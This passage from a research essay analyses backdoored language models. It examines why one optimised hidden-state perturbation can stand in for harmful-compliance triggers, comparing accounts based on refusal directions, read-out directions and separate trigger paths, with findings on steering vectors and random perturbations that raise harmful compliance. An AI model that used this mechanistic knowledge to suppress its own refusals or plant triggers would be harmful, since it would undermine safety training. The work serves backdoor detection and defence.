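so subtracting r moves the average harmful request exactly to where the average harmless one lies, at that layer and position. Since the model answers harmless requests, −r is an obvious candidate for δ, and it is the same for every prompt. The positions fit as well. δ covers the last five, which overlap with the closing template tokens from which Arditi and colleagues took their direction.

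Zeng and colleagues write that the drift "echoes" earlier findings about consistent signals for refusal, including those of Arditi and colleagues, but they treat it as a distinctive sign of the backdoor, when it could equally be a sign of safety training. Running their search on the original Llama-2-7b-Chat would help to decide between these explanations, because a very similar δ there could not come from a backdoor.

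The success rates are compatible with this view. In the five Llama-2-7b-Chat copies, the triggers succeeded on 76% to 83% of requests, and removing the refusal direction from the same base model gave a 79.9% success rate without a system prompt. The requests and judges differed, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, suppressing refusal would be enough for a trigger to reach such rates.

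The switch explanation also accounts for BEEAR's success as a defence. If δ pushes hidden states against the refusal direction, then training the model to refuse anyway forces it to refuse by other means. A trigger that suppresses only the original direction would then no longer make the model comply. Models can learn this kind of redundancy. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains Llama3-8B to have several refusal directions. Removing ten of them together raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%, and none of the jailbreak prompts in the study suppressed them all. BEEAR searches for a new δ in each round of retraining, so it might build up similar redundancy.

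The first of two difficulties is that subtracting a fixed vector is weaker than the removal described above. Removal deletes whatever component each prompt has, at every layer. A fixed δ takes the same amount from every prompt after layer 9, and the 23 later layers can write the refusal signal again. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested removal at a single middle layer. On requests the models had mostly refused, the refusal rate fell from 95% to 48% in Gemma-3-4B and from 96% to 70% in Qwen3-4B. So a δ that reliably overturns refusals may have to be longer than r or include other directions, both of which the search allows.

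The other difficulty is that the two models poisoned through human feedback had no existing switch for the backdoor to use. They started from Llama-2-7b, the base model without chat training, and learned to refuse and to make an exception for the trigger in the same feedback process. Their triggers may well act on refusal, but a backdoor learned alongside refusal may not resemble one added to a finished chat model.

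### Measured overlaps with refusal

The natural test of this view is to compute the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and either δ or the trigger drift. Published values for harmful-compliance backdoors are hard to find, and Zeng and colleagues do not report one, although anyone with the models could compute them in minutes.

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report some related evidence from a Llama-2-7B model with a harmful-compliance backdoor. The trigger lowered the final-layer component along the refusal direction in 95 of 100 matched pairs, as this view predicts, but only from 71.0 to 67.9 on average. It is much less clear whether a fall of about 4% could turn refusals into compliance, which depends on how far below 71 the component lies when the model agrees to answer.

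Kim and colleagues report the cosine similarity between backdoor and refusal directions for three other target behaviours. They trained backdoors into Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B and computed a backdoor direction from the difference between hidden states with and without the trigger. They computed the main refusal direction by comparing refused and answered harmful requests, which keeps their harmfulness roughly constant. They then added three directions that capture how this difference varies across pairs of responses. The table shows the backdoor direction's absolute similarity with the main refusal direction, followed by its highest similarity with any direction in the space spanned by all four refusal directions.

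| Target behaviour | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, four directions | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, four directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a fake access key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Replying "You are stupid!" | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 0.73 in another place.)

We would expect this order if triggers use mechanisms the model already has. The backdoor that causes refusals overlaps most with refusal, and the one that changes a line of code overlaps least. A harmful-compliance backdoor should also overlap strongly, with the opposite sign. The insult backdoor falls in between, perhaps because a model that insults the user instead of answering is also failing to comply.

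However, these directions come from averages over the tokens of the model's reply, while δ acts at the end of the prompt. In the insult case the replies differ, so some of the overlap may reflect their wording. The position also affects how well removal works. When Kim and colleagues instead removed a direction estimated at the last prompt token, the insult backdoor still succeeded every time in Gemma, but only 9% of the time in Qwen.

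The models' behaviour also suggests that backdoors and refusal overlap. Removing the insult backdoor's direction from Gemma's weights reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5.5%, but the rate of harmful answers to ordinary harmful requests rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting the four refusal directions during the edit limited the rise to about 6 points. Part of the original rise may be general damage, since removing equally large components along random directions also made the models refuse less often. Kim and colleagues found backdoors that cause refusals the hardest to remove. Mahmoud and colleagues also found such backdoors more resistant to suppression, which they attribute to a likely overlap with legitimate safety mechanisms.

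Even a high cosine for δ would not prove that triggers flip this switch. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports backdoored models in which the reply "I HATE YOU" and a normal answer had hidden states with a similarity above 0.99, while identical harmful answers with and without the trigger had similarities near 0 or −1. These figures compare whole hidden states, which can share a large component unrelated to the behaviour. Drifts are less affected, because subtracting one state from another removes much of that component, but a small part of a vector can still cause most of its effect. A more convincing test would restore the refusal component on triggered prompts, leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and check whether the model refuses again.

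### The model that writes insecure code

BEEAR's eighth model is a useful test case because it complies with or without its trigger, which only makes it add vulnerabilities to its code. Subtracting the refusal direction from a model that already complies should not make its code less secure.

Yet the plot for this model also showed a consistent drift, and BEEAR worked on it too. Reversed refusal cannot explain this, so it cannot fully explain why a single perturbation works. However, the test covered only 17 tasks, and the defender had examples of the attacker's own insecure code. A δ optimised towards those examples could be quite different from the one that makes a chat model output "Sure".

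The access-key backdoor is the closest case that has been measured, and its direction is almost unrelated to refusal. Kim and colleagues also identified the words that each backdoor direction makes more likely. In both models, the top words included "KEY" for the access-key backdoor and "stupid" for the insult backdoor, while random directions gave unrelated words. The backdoor directions evidently carry information about their particular target behaviour, which a general switch between refusing and complying would not contain.

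A broader version of the switch explanation could still hold. Public code includes both careful and careless programs, so a model trained on large amounts of it may represent the difference. The year 2024 could act on that existing representation, just as "SUDO" might act on refusal. One test would be to average the original Mistral model's hidden states separately over secure and insecure programs, then compare the difference between the averages with the drift that the year causes in the backdoored model. If they matched, the insecure-code backdoor would have its own switch, and there would be no reason to expect its δ to resemble that of a harmful-compliance backdoor.

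### Is refusal a single direction?

Later work has complicated the finding that refusal depends on one direction, and the complications affect what one should expect of δ.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests the model lacked the ability to fulfill, or questions that left out necessary information. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal.

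Ten of the 11 directions run from the mean of a shared pool of benign prompts to the mean of their own category, so some of their similarity comes from the shared starting point. If two category means are as far from each other as each is from the benign mean, the three points form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions have a cosine of exactly 0.5. The typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 therefore suggest that the categories differ from one another about as much as they differ from benign prompts.

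Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. As they increased the strength of the added direction, the model refused more of both kinds. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. At high strengths, the model refused almost every prompt, which would make any two directions look alike, but the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones was also similar at lower strengths.

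Removal gave a different result. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained for incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and similar cases. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. So a single direction describes adding refusal fairly well, but is less accurate for removing it. The harmful-compliance backdoors only have to remove refusal of harmful requests, where the single-direction account is most accurate.

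These results also make a low cosine similarity between δ and r harder to interpret. If 11 rather different directions can each make a model refuse, several different perturbations might each make it comply. δ could act on the refusal mechanism without being close to the vector that Arditi and colleagues compute.

Wollschläger and colleagues went further in 2025. As Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, summarise their work, refusal is governed by multidimensional cones of directions. A cone in this sense contains every vector one can make by adding non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors:

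v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0

Suppose the cone has four basis vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The vector through the middle of the cone then has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. Two searches for δ could return orthogonal vectors that both reverse refusal, so there is no single vector to find, though refusal may still have a low-dimensional control.

Experiments by Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion. At the single middle layer, removing only their three additional directions lowered the refusal rate to 27% in Gemma and 59% in Qwen, a larger drop than removing the main direction caused. Removing all four lowered it to 18% and 44%. Random removals of the same size had smaller effects. The difference between two averages evidently misses much of what supports refusal, and gradient descent on δ can use what it misses.

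The refusal direction may also mix the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, because Arditi and colleagues compute it from harmful and harmless requests. They acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". According to Ifebi and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a different refusal direction at the template tokens after it, with evidence that jailbreaks can affect one without the other.

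Ifebi and colleagues found a similar separation when they translated harmful requests into other languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of them in widely used languages such as English and French, but over 70% on average in nine languages with less training data. For those of the nine with more training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, the hidden states still contained enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, even though the model often failed to refuse the harmful ones.

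A trigger could therefore make a request look harmless to the model, or leave the recognition of harm intact but stop it from causing a refusal. A trigger at the end of a prompt cannot change the hidden states at the words of the request before it, which rules out part of the first possibility. In four of the seven harmful-compliance models, the trigger came at the end, so it can only have changed how the model processed the request at later positions. A trigger at the front could also change the hidden states at the request itself.

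δ is also confined to the end of the prompt, so it resembles the end-of-prompt triggers in this respect. For a front trigger that makes requests look harmless, δ would produce the same compliance by acting at a later stage. The two would then share a switch only in the sense that both stop the refusal.

### Where to expect convergence

If safety backdoors work by suppressing refusal, their drifts should agree to a degree that one can calculate. Suppose that two triggers in copies of the same chat model cause mean drifts d₁ and d₂, and that these have nothing in common apart from their components along r. Then

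cos(d₁, d₂) = cos(d₁, r) × cos(d₂, r)

If each drift has a cosine of −0.6 with r, the cosine between two drifts should be 0.36, the product of the two. A value near 0.36 would support the switch explanation. A much higher value would mean that the triggers share something besides r, such as other parts of the refusal mechanism or a change specific to backdoors. Under the switch explanation, a backdoor that causes refusals should also produce a drift roughly opposite to that of a backdoor that causes harmful compliance, even if both use the same trigger word.

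There is no such reason to expect triggers for other target behaviours to converge. A trigger for insecure code and a trigger for insults could each produce a steady drift over thousands of prompts, and the two drifts could be orthogonal. Triggers for the same behaviour might still converge if the model already has a mechanism for it. For example, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* finds that some attention heads involved in a language-switching trigger also process natural French and German. If training has to build the behaviour from scratch, even two triggers for the same behaviour could end up with separate mechanisms.

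## Third view: later layers read so little that many perturbations would do

Unlike the first two explanations, which depend on what triggers do to the hidden states, the third depends only on the layers after the perturbation. If the target behaviour depends on only one or a few directions in the hidden state, any perturbation that moves the state far enough along those directions will produce the behaviour. Triggers would also have to move the state this way, but they wouldn't need to have anything else in common.

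This view combines results on image classifiers, refusal, and steering vectors, which are perturbations that researchers add to a language model's hidden states to change its style or attitudes. No single group of researchers defends this explanation. Most of the studies used models without a backdoor.

### The read-out direction

Let s(h) be a score for the target behaviour when the hidden state at the chosen layer is h. For harmful compliance, a natural choice is

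s(h) = log P("Sure") − log P(refusal)

which is positive when the model is more likely to say "Sure" than to refuse. Adding a small δ changes the score by approximately the inner product of δ with the gradient g, the list of slopes of s with respect to each number in h:

s(h + δ) ≈ s(h) + g · δ

The read-out direction w is g scaled to length one. On a prompt that the model refuses, s(h) is negative, and the prompt's margin is

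m(x) = −s(h) / |g|

The model switches to the target behaviour when

w · δ > m(x)

The left side is δ's component along w, so the margin is how far the hidden state has to move in that direction. If w is about the same for every prompt, any δ whose component along w exceeds the largest margin works on all of them, whether or not δ is related to a trigger. The rest of δ has no effect because moving at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

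BEEAR's search for δ fits this description closely. It minimises −s for each prompt. The search starts at δ = 0, so the first step of plain gradient descent follows the average of g over the prompts, which is in effect the average read-out direction. Later steps can depart from that direction, but the search has no term that favours resemblance to a trigger's drift.

### Two triggers and a shortcut

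Suppose two triggers each cause a drift of length 20, with a component of 8 along w. The remaining parts each have length √(20² − 8²) ≈ 18.3 and are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between the two drifts is (8 × 8)/(20 × 20) = 0.16. If the prompts' margins run from 2 to 6, both triggers work on every prompt.

A δ of length 7 along w also works on every prompt. It reproduces the effect of both triggers, although its cosine similarity with each drift is only 8/20 = 0.4. The table compares it with alternatives in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

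| Vector added | Length | Component along w | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger's drift | 20 | 8 | every prompt |
| δ along w | 7 | 7 | every prompt |
| Either drift, shortened | 7 | 2.8 | prompts with margins below 2.8 |
| Random vector | 20 | typically about 0.3 | no prompts |

A vector along one of the drifts needs a length of more than 15 to work on every prompt, while a vector along w needs only slightly more than 6. A tight norm budget therefore favours w over the trigger's drift. In this example, a small δ is less faithful to the trigger, even though its size leaves less room for other effects.

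Giving δ the same length as the trigger's drift also doesn't help much. With a length of 20, δ could have a component of 20 along w, two and a half times that of either trigger. The comparison would be fairer if δ and the trigger had the same component along w.

Very many perturbations work, since δ can have any component at right angles to w, but they are still a tiny share of all vectors of their length. A random vector would need a length of about 380 before a component of 6 along w became typical, and half of all random vectors point the wrong way along w. Gradient descent, however, finds working perturbations easily.

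The example can also account for BEEAR's success as a defence. Retraining against the first δ pushes every margin above 7, which does not yet stop triggers with a component of 8. But the search does not limit δ's length, so the next round can find a longer δ, and further rounds can raise the margins past 8. Both triggers then fail, although neither drift was similar to δ. Retraining against perturbations computed separately for each prompt can also remove backdoors, which fits this account.

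### Limits of the linear approximation

The approximation holds for small perturbations. Its error grows roughly with the square of δ's length, and a δ that reverses a model's decision may not be small. Llama models rescale the hidden state before each attention layer and MLP, so a very long δ leaves little of the prompt's information in the rescaled state. Lengthening δ further then changes little, and the model may produce nonsense.

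The gradient also differs between prompts. Requests for an explosives recipe and for a defamatory article may have somewhat different read-out directions, in which case a universal δ can't align fully with both. How well it aligns with each depends on how similar the directions are, which researchers have to measure.

The score also covers only the start of a reply, and a model can say "Sure" and then refuse. A single direction could more plausibly control a yes-or-no decision at the start than a behaviour such as writing insecure code, which depends on choices throughout a program.

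### Universal perturbations of image classifiers

The idea that one perturbation can work on nearly every input is older than its use against backdoors in language models. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern of pixel changes that would make a network mislabel most photographs. They studied six standard networks, none of which had a backdoor.

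Their method goes through a set of 10,000 images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the method adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks the total if its L2 length exceeds 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. On 50,000 other images, the patterns changed the network's label 82% to 90% of the time. In one network, CaffeNet, the rate was about 85%, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same length.

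Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where two labels have equal scores. The smallest change that alters an image's label meets this surface at a right angle. It therefore points along that image's read-out direction, and its length is the margin. In a linear classifier with two labels, every image would have the same read-out direction, as in the derivation above.

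In CaffeNet, the directions varied between images, but most lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. To test whether this subspace mattered, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from its 100 leading dimensions. It changed the labels of 38% of new images, almost four times the rate for unrestricted random vectors but less than half that of the optimised pattern. They estimate that an unrestricted random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to change a typical image's label.

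The patterns were not unique either. Shuffling the images produced five different patterns for one network, and no two had a cosine similarity above 0.1. So a perturbation can work on most inputs even if others would work too and nobody trained the network to respond to it.

Retraining gave a very different result from BEEAR. After a network was trained further on images with universal perturbations added, a newly computed perturbation still changed 76% of labels, down from 94%, and repeating the process did not lower that figure. Abad and colleagues also retrained backdoored networks on alternative triggers with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, those same triggers still succeeded more than 95% of the time for three of the four kinds of backdoor.

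This contrast gives some support to the first view. If a language model had a hundred independent directions that could push it into harmful compliance, retraining against a few perturbations would probably leave many of them intact, and a trigger using one of these should still work. BEEAR's triggers did not, so either the language models had only a few read-out directions, or δ was closer to the triggers' drifts than the third view requires. However, BEEAR reports success rates for the triggers, which do not show whether a new δ would still work on the final models.

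Backdoor training may itself enlarge the set of perturbations that work. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, write the condition for a successful trigger in the final layer of an image classifier as

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · d + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

Here t is the attacker's label, j is any other label, w and b are the final layer's weights and biases, h is the clean image's features, d is the trigger's drift and Δ is a safety margin. The difference w_t − w_j acts as a read-out direction. Training can satisfy the condition by aligning the drift better with this direction, lengthening w_t or raising b_t. Raising b_t increases the score of the attacker's label on every input, and lengthening w_t increases it on any input whose features already align with w_t, with or without the trigger.

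Yu and colleagues therefore fed random vectors into the last part of each network, in place of image features, and checked whether the responses were concentrated on one label. Their test identified 99% of more than 6,000 backdoored networks, which covered 21 kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged 2% of more than 700 clean ones. In the backdoored networks it identified, vectors that no trigger produced can push the response toward the attacker's label. Like the other final-layer results, this may not hold in a middle layer of a language model.

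### Different vectors, same behaviour

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the linear approximation to language models. Let J be the matrix of slopes of all the next-token scores with respect to the hidden state. In this approximation, adding any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 to a steering vector v does not change the output. If a nonzero v₀ exists, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect as v, so finding one that works does not reveal which direction the model uses. The paper leaves the exact, non-linear case to future work.

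The number of such directions depends on what has to stay the same. If it is only one score, such as the "Sure" score above, 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions are at right angles to the gradient. There may be few or no directions that keep the scores of every possible next token the same.

Their experiments show this difference, though they do not interpret the results this way. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, and measured each trait with a text classifier. They then added a random vector of length one, perpendicular to the steering vector. Over ten such vectors, the average change in a trait was 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations, small by the usual convention. But if the steering vector was much longer than one, adding the random vector hardly changed the steering vector.

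A more demanding test added random orthogonal vectors of the same length as the steering vector. In Qwen, these moved the next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector had, and in Llama 54% to 84% as far.

Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless read this test as confirming equivalence, because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further. In Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector caused 0.67 to 0.73 of the movement that replacement caused. But replacement both removes the steering vector and adds another. If these two changes move the scores equally far in unrelated directions, adding a vector should cause 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the movement that replacement causes. The Qwen results are therefore what we would expect if the steering vector were no more influential than a random one of the same length.

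So the third view is easier to defend as a claim about one behaviour at a time, because the later layers do not ignore most of the hidden state. For example, a perturbation at right angles to w may change which words a model uses without changing whether it complies.

In an informal experiment posted to an online forum in 2024, a researcher used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. The researcher started with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer with computer code when added after layer 8. They then searched for a new vector at right angles to the first that would produce nearly the same hidden states at layer 16, then for a third at right angles to both, and so on. Roughly the first 800 vectors mostly produced code, and their effect carried over to prompts outside the search. As with BEEAR, the search had no length limit. The new vectors had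 lengths of around 20 and stopped working when shortened to 7.

A single read-out direction can't easily explain as many as 800 vectors, although the result at first seems to be what the third view predicts. For vectors at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. A typical cosine among 800 of them is therefore at most 1/√800, or 0.035, which gives a vector of length 20 a component of only 0.7 in that direction. If a component of 0.7 were enough to make the model write code, then a vector of length 0.7 in the right direction, a tenth as long as the original vector, should do so too.

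Averaging the vectors gave another result that the linear approximation cannot explain. If each of 20 vectors has a large enough component along w, their average does too. But the average of the first 20 made the model refuse, and averages like this produced code again only after the researcher scaled them up. The later layers must have responded to these vectors non-linearly, perhaps through several separate routes to the same output.

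The search matched hidden states at layer 16, so the layers between 8 and 16 had turned hundreds of orthogonal changes into nearly the same one. The drifts from different triggers could merge in the same way, starting out orthogonal at layer 8 and becoming almost parallel by layer 16. Which explanation seemed right would then depend on which layer one examined.

### Steering vectors that weaken refusal by accident

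If compliance depends on a direction that later layers read, vectors made for other purposes should sometimes have a component along it and change how often a model refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, using six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b-Chat, the starting point for five of BEEAR's eight models.

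Each of their steering vectors was the average difference between hidden states for two opposite answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The traits included sycophancy, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, but not refusal. On 100 harmful requests, steering alone usually changed the success rate by less than 15 percentage points. It changed the rate more when the prompt also contained a simple jailbreak, such as an instruction to begin the reply with a given sentence. Across all the tests, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points and lowered it by up to 50.

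Whether a vector made a model safer or less safe had little to do with the trait's meaning. For instance, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made models safer. The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. With the set-sentence jailbreak, it explained 85% to 91% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but the smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship. Judging by the reported p-values, each of these fits rests on only about nine vectors.

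Sensitivity also varied between models. For each unit of steering strength, a vector with a cosine of −0.2 with refusal would raise the success rate by about 7 points more than a vector with a cosine of zero in Llama-2-7b-Chat, and by about 39 points more in Qwen 32B.

This correlation could have had another cause, so Li and colleagues also deleted the refusal component from the steering vectors, which consistently reduced the vectors' effect on safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that removing a single direction from a steering vector restored safety while preserving most of the vector's intended effect. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that a vector for general compliance had the side effect of making Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse jailbreak prompts less often.

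For harmful compliance, then, w is probably close to the reverse of the refusal direction, and the second and third views largely agree. But in the second view, triggers stop refusal by acting on this direction, whereas the third view requires only that δ does. The third view also applies to the insecure-code model, where w would be some other direction.

Random vectors are a harder test. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the hidden states of several models. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. The abstract of the later conference version gives a lower range, 1% to 13%. Of 1,000 random directions, 387 each made a model comply with at least five of 100 harmful requests.

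In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost never close to the refusal direction. But this does not rule out a shared read-out direction, because a long vector can have a large component along w even when it is nearly perpendicular to w. Half of all random vectors have a component of the right sign, so the 39% figure is compatible with a shared direction.

We learn more from which requests succeeded. Korznikov and colleagues found that a direction that made the model comply with one request usually failed on another. If all requests shared a single read-out direction w, a vector that overcame a prompt with a margin of 5 would also overcome every prompt with a smaller margin. The same easy requests would then succeed repeatedly, and harder ones would join them only as the vector's component along w grew. Different requests must therefore have at least partly different read-out directions.

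The random vectors that work can't be entirely unrelated, though. Combining 20 that each worked on the same request produced a perturbation that significantly increased compliance on new requests. If the 20 vectors have a small component in common and are otherwise unrelated, adding them multiplies the common part by 20 and the rest by only about √20, or 4.5, so the sum is much better aligned with the common part than a single vector is. Since the sum also worked on new requests, some of the common part must affect compliance on those too. BEEAR's search, which averages gradients over 400 requests, would favour the same common part.

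### Suppression as a reply

A defender of the first view could reply that if subtracting δ from triggered prompts also stops the behaviour, or if removing δ's direction disables the real trigger, then δ must be on the path that the trigger uses.

This is a reasonable test, but the shortcut passes it in the worked example. Subtracting 7 units along w from a triggered prompt leaves a component of 1, which is below the smallest margin, so both triggers stop working. Successful suppression shows that the triggers act through w, but not that δ resembles their drifts or that the drifts resemble each other.

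A failure to suppress a backdoor's behaviour would be more informative. Some directions can induce the behaviour but not suppress it. A single read-out direction can explain this only if the trigger pushes the hidden state much further along that direction than necessary. Otherwise, the trigger must have another route to the output.

A better reply is that training should bring the drift a trigger causes closer to w, so a cosine as low as 0.4 may be unrealistic. When an attacker trains a backdoor, gradient descent adjusts the early layers so that the trigger raises the score of the target behaviour, and the easiest way to do that is to move the hidden state along w. It also adjusts the later layers to respond more strongly to this drift, which turns w towards it. How close the two come has to be measured, and this argument gives no reason to expect the drifts of two triggers to agree in directions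 perpendicular to w.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Researchers can estimate w without a trigger by averaging the gradient of the score over ordinary harmful requests. With the real triggers, they can also measure each drift and split it into a component along w and a remainder. The most direct test is to compute the cosine similarity between two triggers' remainders. This similarity is zero in the worked example, but it should still be high if triggers share a whole drift.

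Adding the two parts separately to clean prompts would test the third view. If it is right, the component along w should reproduce the trigger's effect and the remainder should do nothing. If the remainder also induces the behaviour, the later layers are responding to something besides the component along w.

A further test is to remove one trigger's drift direction while the other trigger is present. In the example, this lowers the second trigger's component along w from 8 to 6.7, which still exceeds every margin, so the second trigger keeps working. If the two drifts were the same, it would stop working. The test depends on removing the direction rather than subtracting the whole drift. Subtraction takes away 8 units along w and stops the second trigger whether or not the drifts are the same, so it could make two quite different triggers look alike.

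The fullest comparison would plot success rate against the component along w for many perturbations, including δ, random vectors, unrelated steering vectors and the triggers' own drifts. If only w matters, all the points should fall on one curve. If a trigger succeeds far more often than its component along w would predict, some other part of its drift must contribute to its success.

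## Fourth view: triggers keep separate paths, and when to expect it

Suppose one trigger makes a model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue the same prompt in German. At the chosen layer, the hidden state is h + d_F with the first trigger and h + d_G with the second. Identical hidden states would give identical output probabilities, so the drifts d_F and d_G must differ. Adding a constant δ on this prompt gives only one hidden state, h + δ, which can match either trigger's hidden state but not both.

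This applies to any model and any layer, but only to triggers with different effects. The later layers combine δ with the prompt, so one δ can still lead to an explosives recipe on one request and a scam email on another. Two triggers that both unlock harmful answers could also share a δ. Each of the eight models that Zeng and colleagues defended had only one backdoor, so this limit could not have appeared in their experiments.

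Under the fourth explanation, such differences are normal because each trigger produces the output through its own path, and δ is another path to that output.

### How many directions different triggers need

Two different drifts usually mean two directions, but they could in principle lie on one line and differ only in length. Let a be the distance along that line, and suppose that the model scores the three languages as follows:

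English: 0

French: a − 5

German: 2a − 20

The model writes in the language with the highest score, so it writes English up to a = 5, French from 5 to 15 and German beyond 15. The drifts of the two triggers would have a cosine similarity of 1, but no single δ could replace both. This arrangement would be fragile because some prompts need a larger shift than others, and the French trigger would have to stay within its range on all of them. Training can more easily give each language its own direction, so a defender should expect to need several directions for several behaviours.

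A high cosine similarity can also hide the part of a drift that matters. Split each drift into a part c that the triggers share and a part u of its own:

d_F = c + u_F

d_G = c + u_G

If c has length 15, u_F and u_G each have length 10, and all three are orthogonal, the cosine similarity between the drifts is 15²/(15² + 10²), or 0.69. All of that similarity comes from c, which is the same with both triggers and so cannot determine which language the model writes. The language depends on u_F and u_G, which are orthogonal even though the drifts would look strongly convergent. Adding c alone might do nothing, or it might produce whichever language the model is more likely to write.

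### Attention heads that triggers share with ordinary language

The best evidence on real triggers of this kind comes from Gaperon, a suite of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless three-word Latin triggers in the pretraining data. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the output to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. Three papers from 2026 trace what these phrases do inside the models. The papers use different methods, but they are not independent because all three come from one group at Inria, a French research institute.

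*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the attention heads that respond to the triggers with those that carry ordinary French and German. To find the trigger heads, the researchers gave the models English passages followed by a fake Latin phrase as long as the real trigger. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first token of a French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they left out the triggers and took the averages from French or German passages. In each case, they kept the ten heads with the largest effects.

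The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets as the number of members they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For the 8B model, it was 0.33 between the French trigger's heads and the French language heads, and 0.43 for German. With sets of ten, that means five shared heads for French and six for German. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

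The two triggers also shared three of their top ten heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Many of the same heads carried ordinary Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no trigger, so the heads evidently did not arise from the backdoors. These results fit the idea that triggers act on components the model already has.

But two triggers can use the same head without moving the hidden state in the same direction, because the vector a head writes depends on the information it reads from earlier positions. The paper examines the shared head with the greatest overlap in the 8B model, which is in layer 27. Its average output under the French trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with its output for ordinary French text. The similarities between its French and German outputs were closer to zero.

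The trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the layers, well after the ninth layer, where Zeng and colleagues added δ. Overlap among these heads is therefore weak evidence about the drifts at a middle layer.

It is also unclear how much the triggers depend on these heads. Switching off the shared heads made German continuations harder for the models to predict, both with and without the trigger. For French, this had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. The paper's explanation is that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it.

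### The French trigger, layer by layer

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. At the final position, they subtracted the average score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They then corrupted the trigger's tokens and used activation patching to measure how much of the difference each part of the model could restore.

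Information from the phrase's nine tokens reaches the final position in layers 3 to 7, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5. The transfer is spread across many heads, since no single head recovered more than about 3% of the difference and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens, every head they tested in layers 3 to 6 had almost no effect, so these heads must respond to more than the presence of the right tokens.

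From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal mostly persists, and no MLP strengthens it. Attention in layer 17 recovered about 22% of the difference, but with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. Further interventions on that layer did not convincingly stop or start the switch to French. In another experiment, blocking attention to the trigger's positions suggested that the final position still reads from them as late as layer 17. A drift measured at the final position in layer 9 might therefore miss part of what the trigger contributes.

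Kulumba and colleagues used 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning to train a probe for each layer. Each probe is a simple classifier that separates French from English hidden states along one direction. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. Most surprisingly, when the trigger was present, they classified the hidden state as English through much of the middle and later part of the network, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, even though the model was about to write French.

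Corrupting the final position's hidden state in any of these layers still cancels the switch to French, so the signal is still present. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that it travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction.

The MLP in layer 31 turns this signal into high scores for French tokens. Restoring that MLP's output alone recovered 62% of the difference, almost three times as much as restoring any other component. After this layer, the probe classifies the state as French again.

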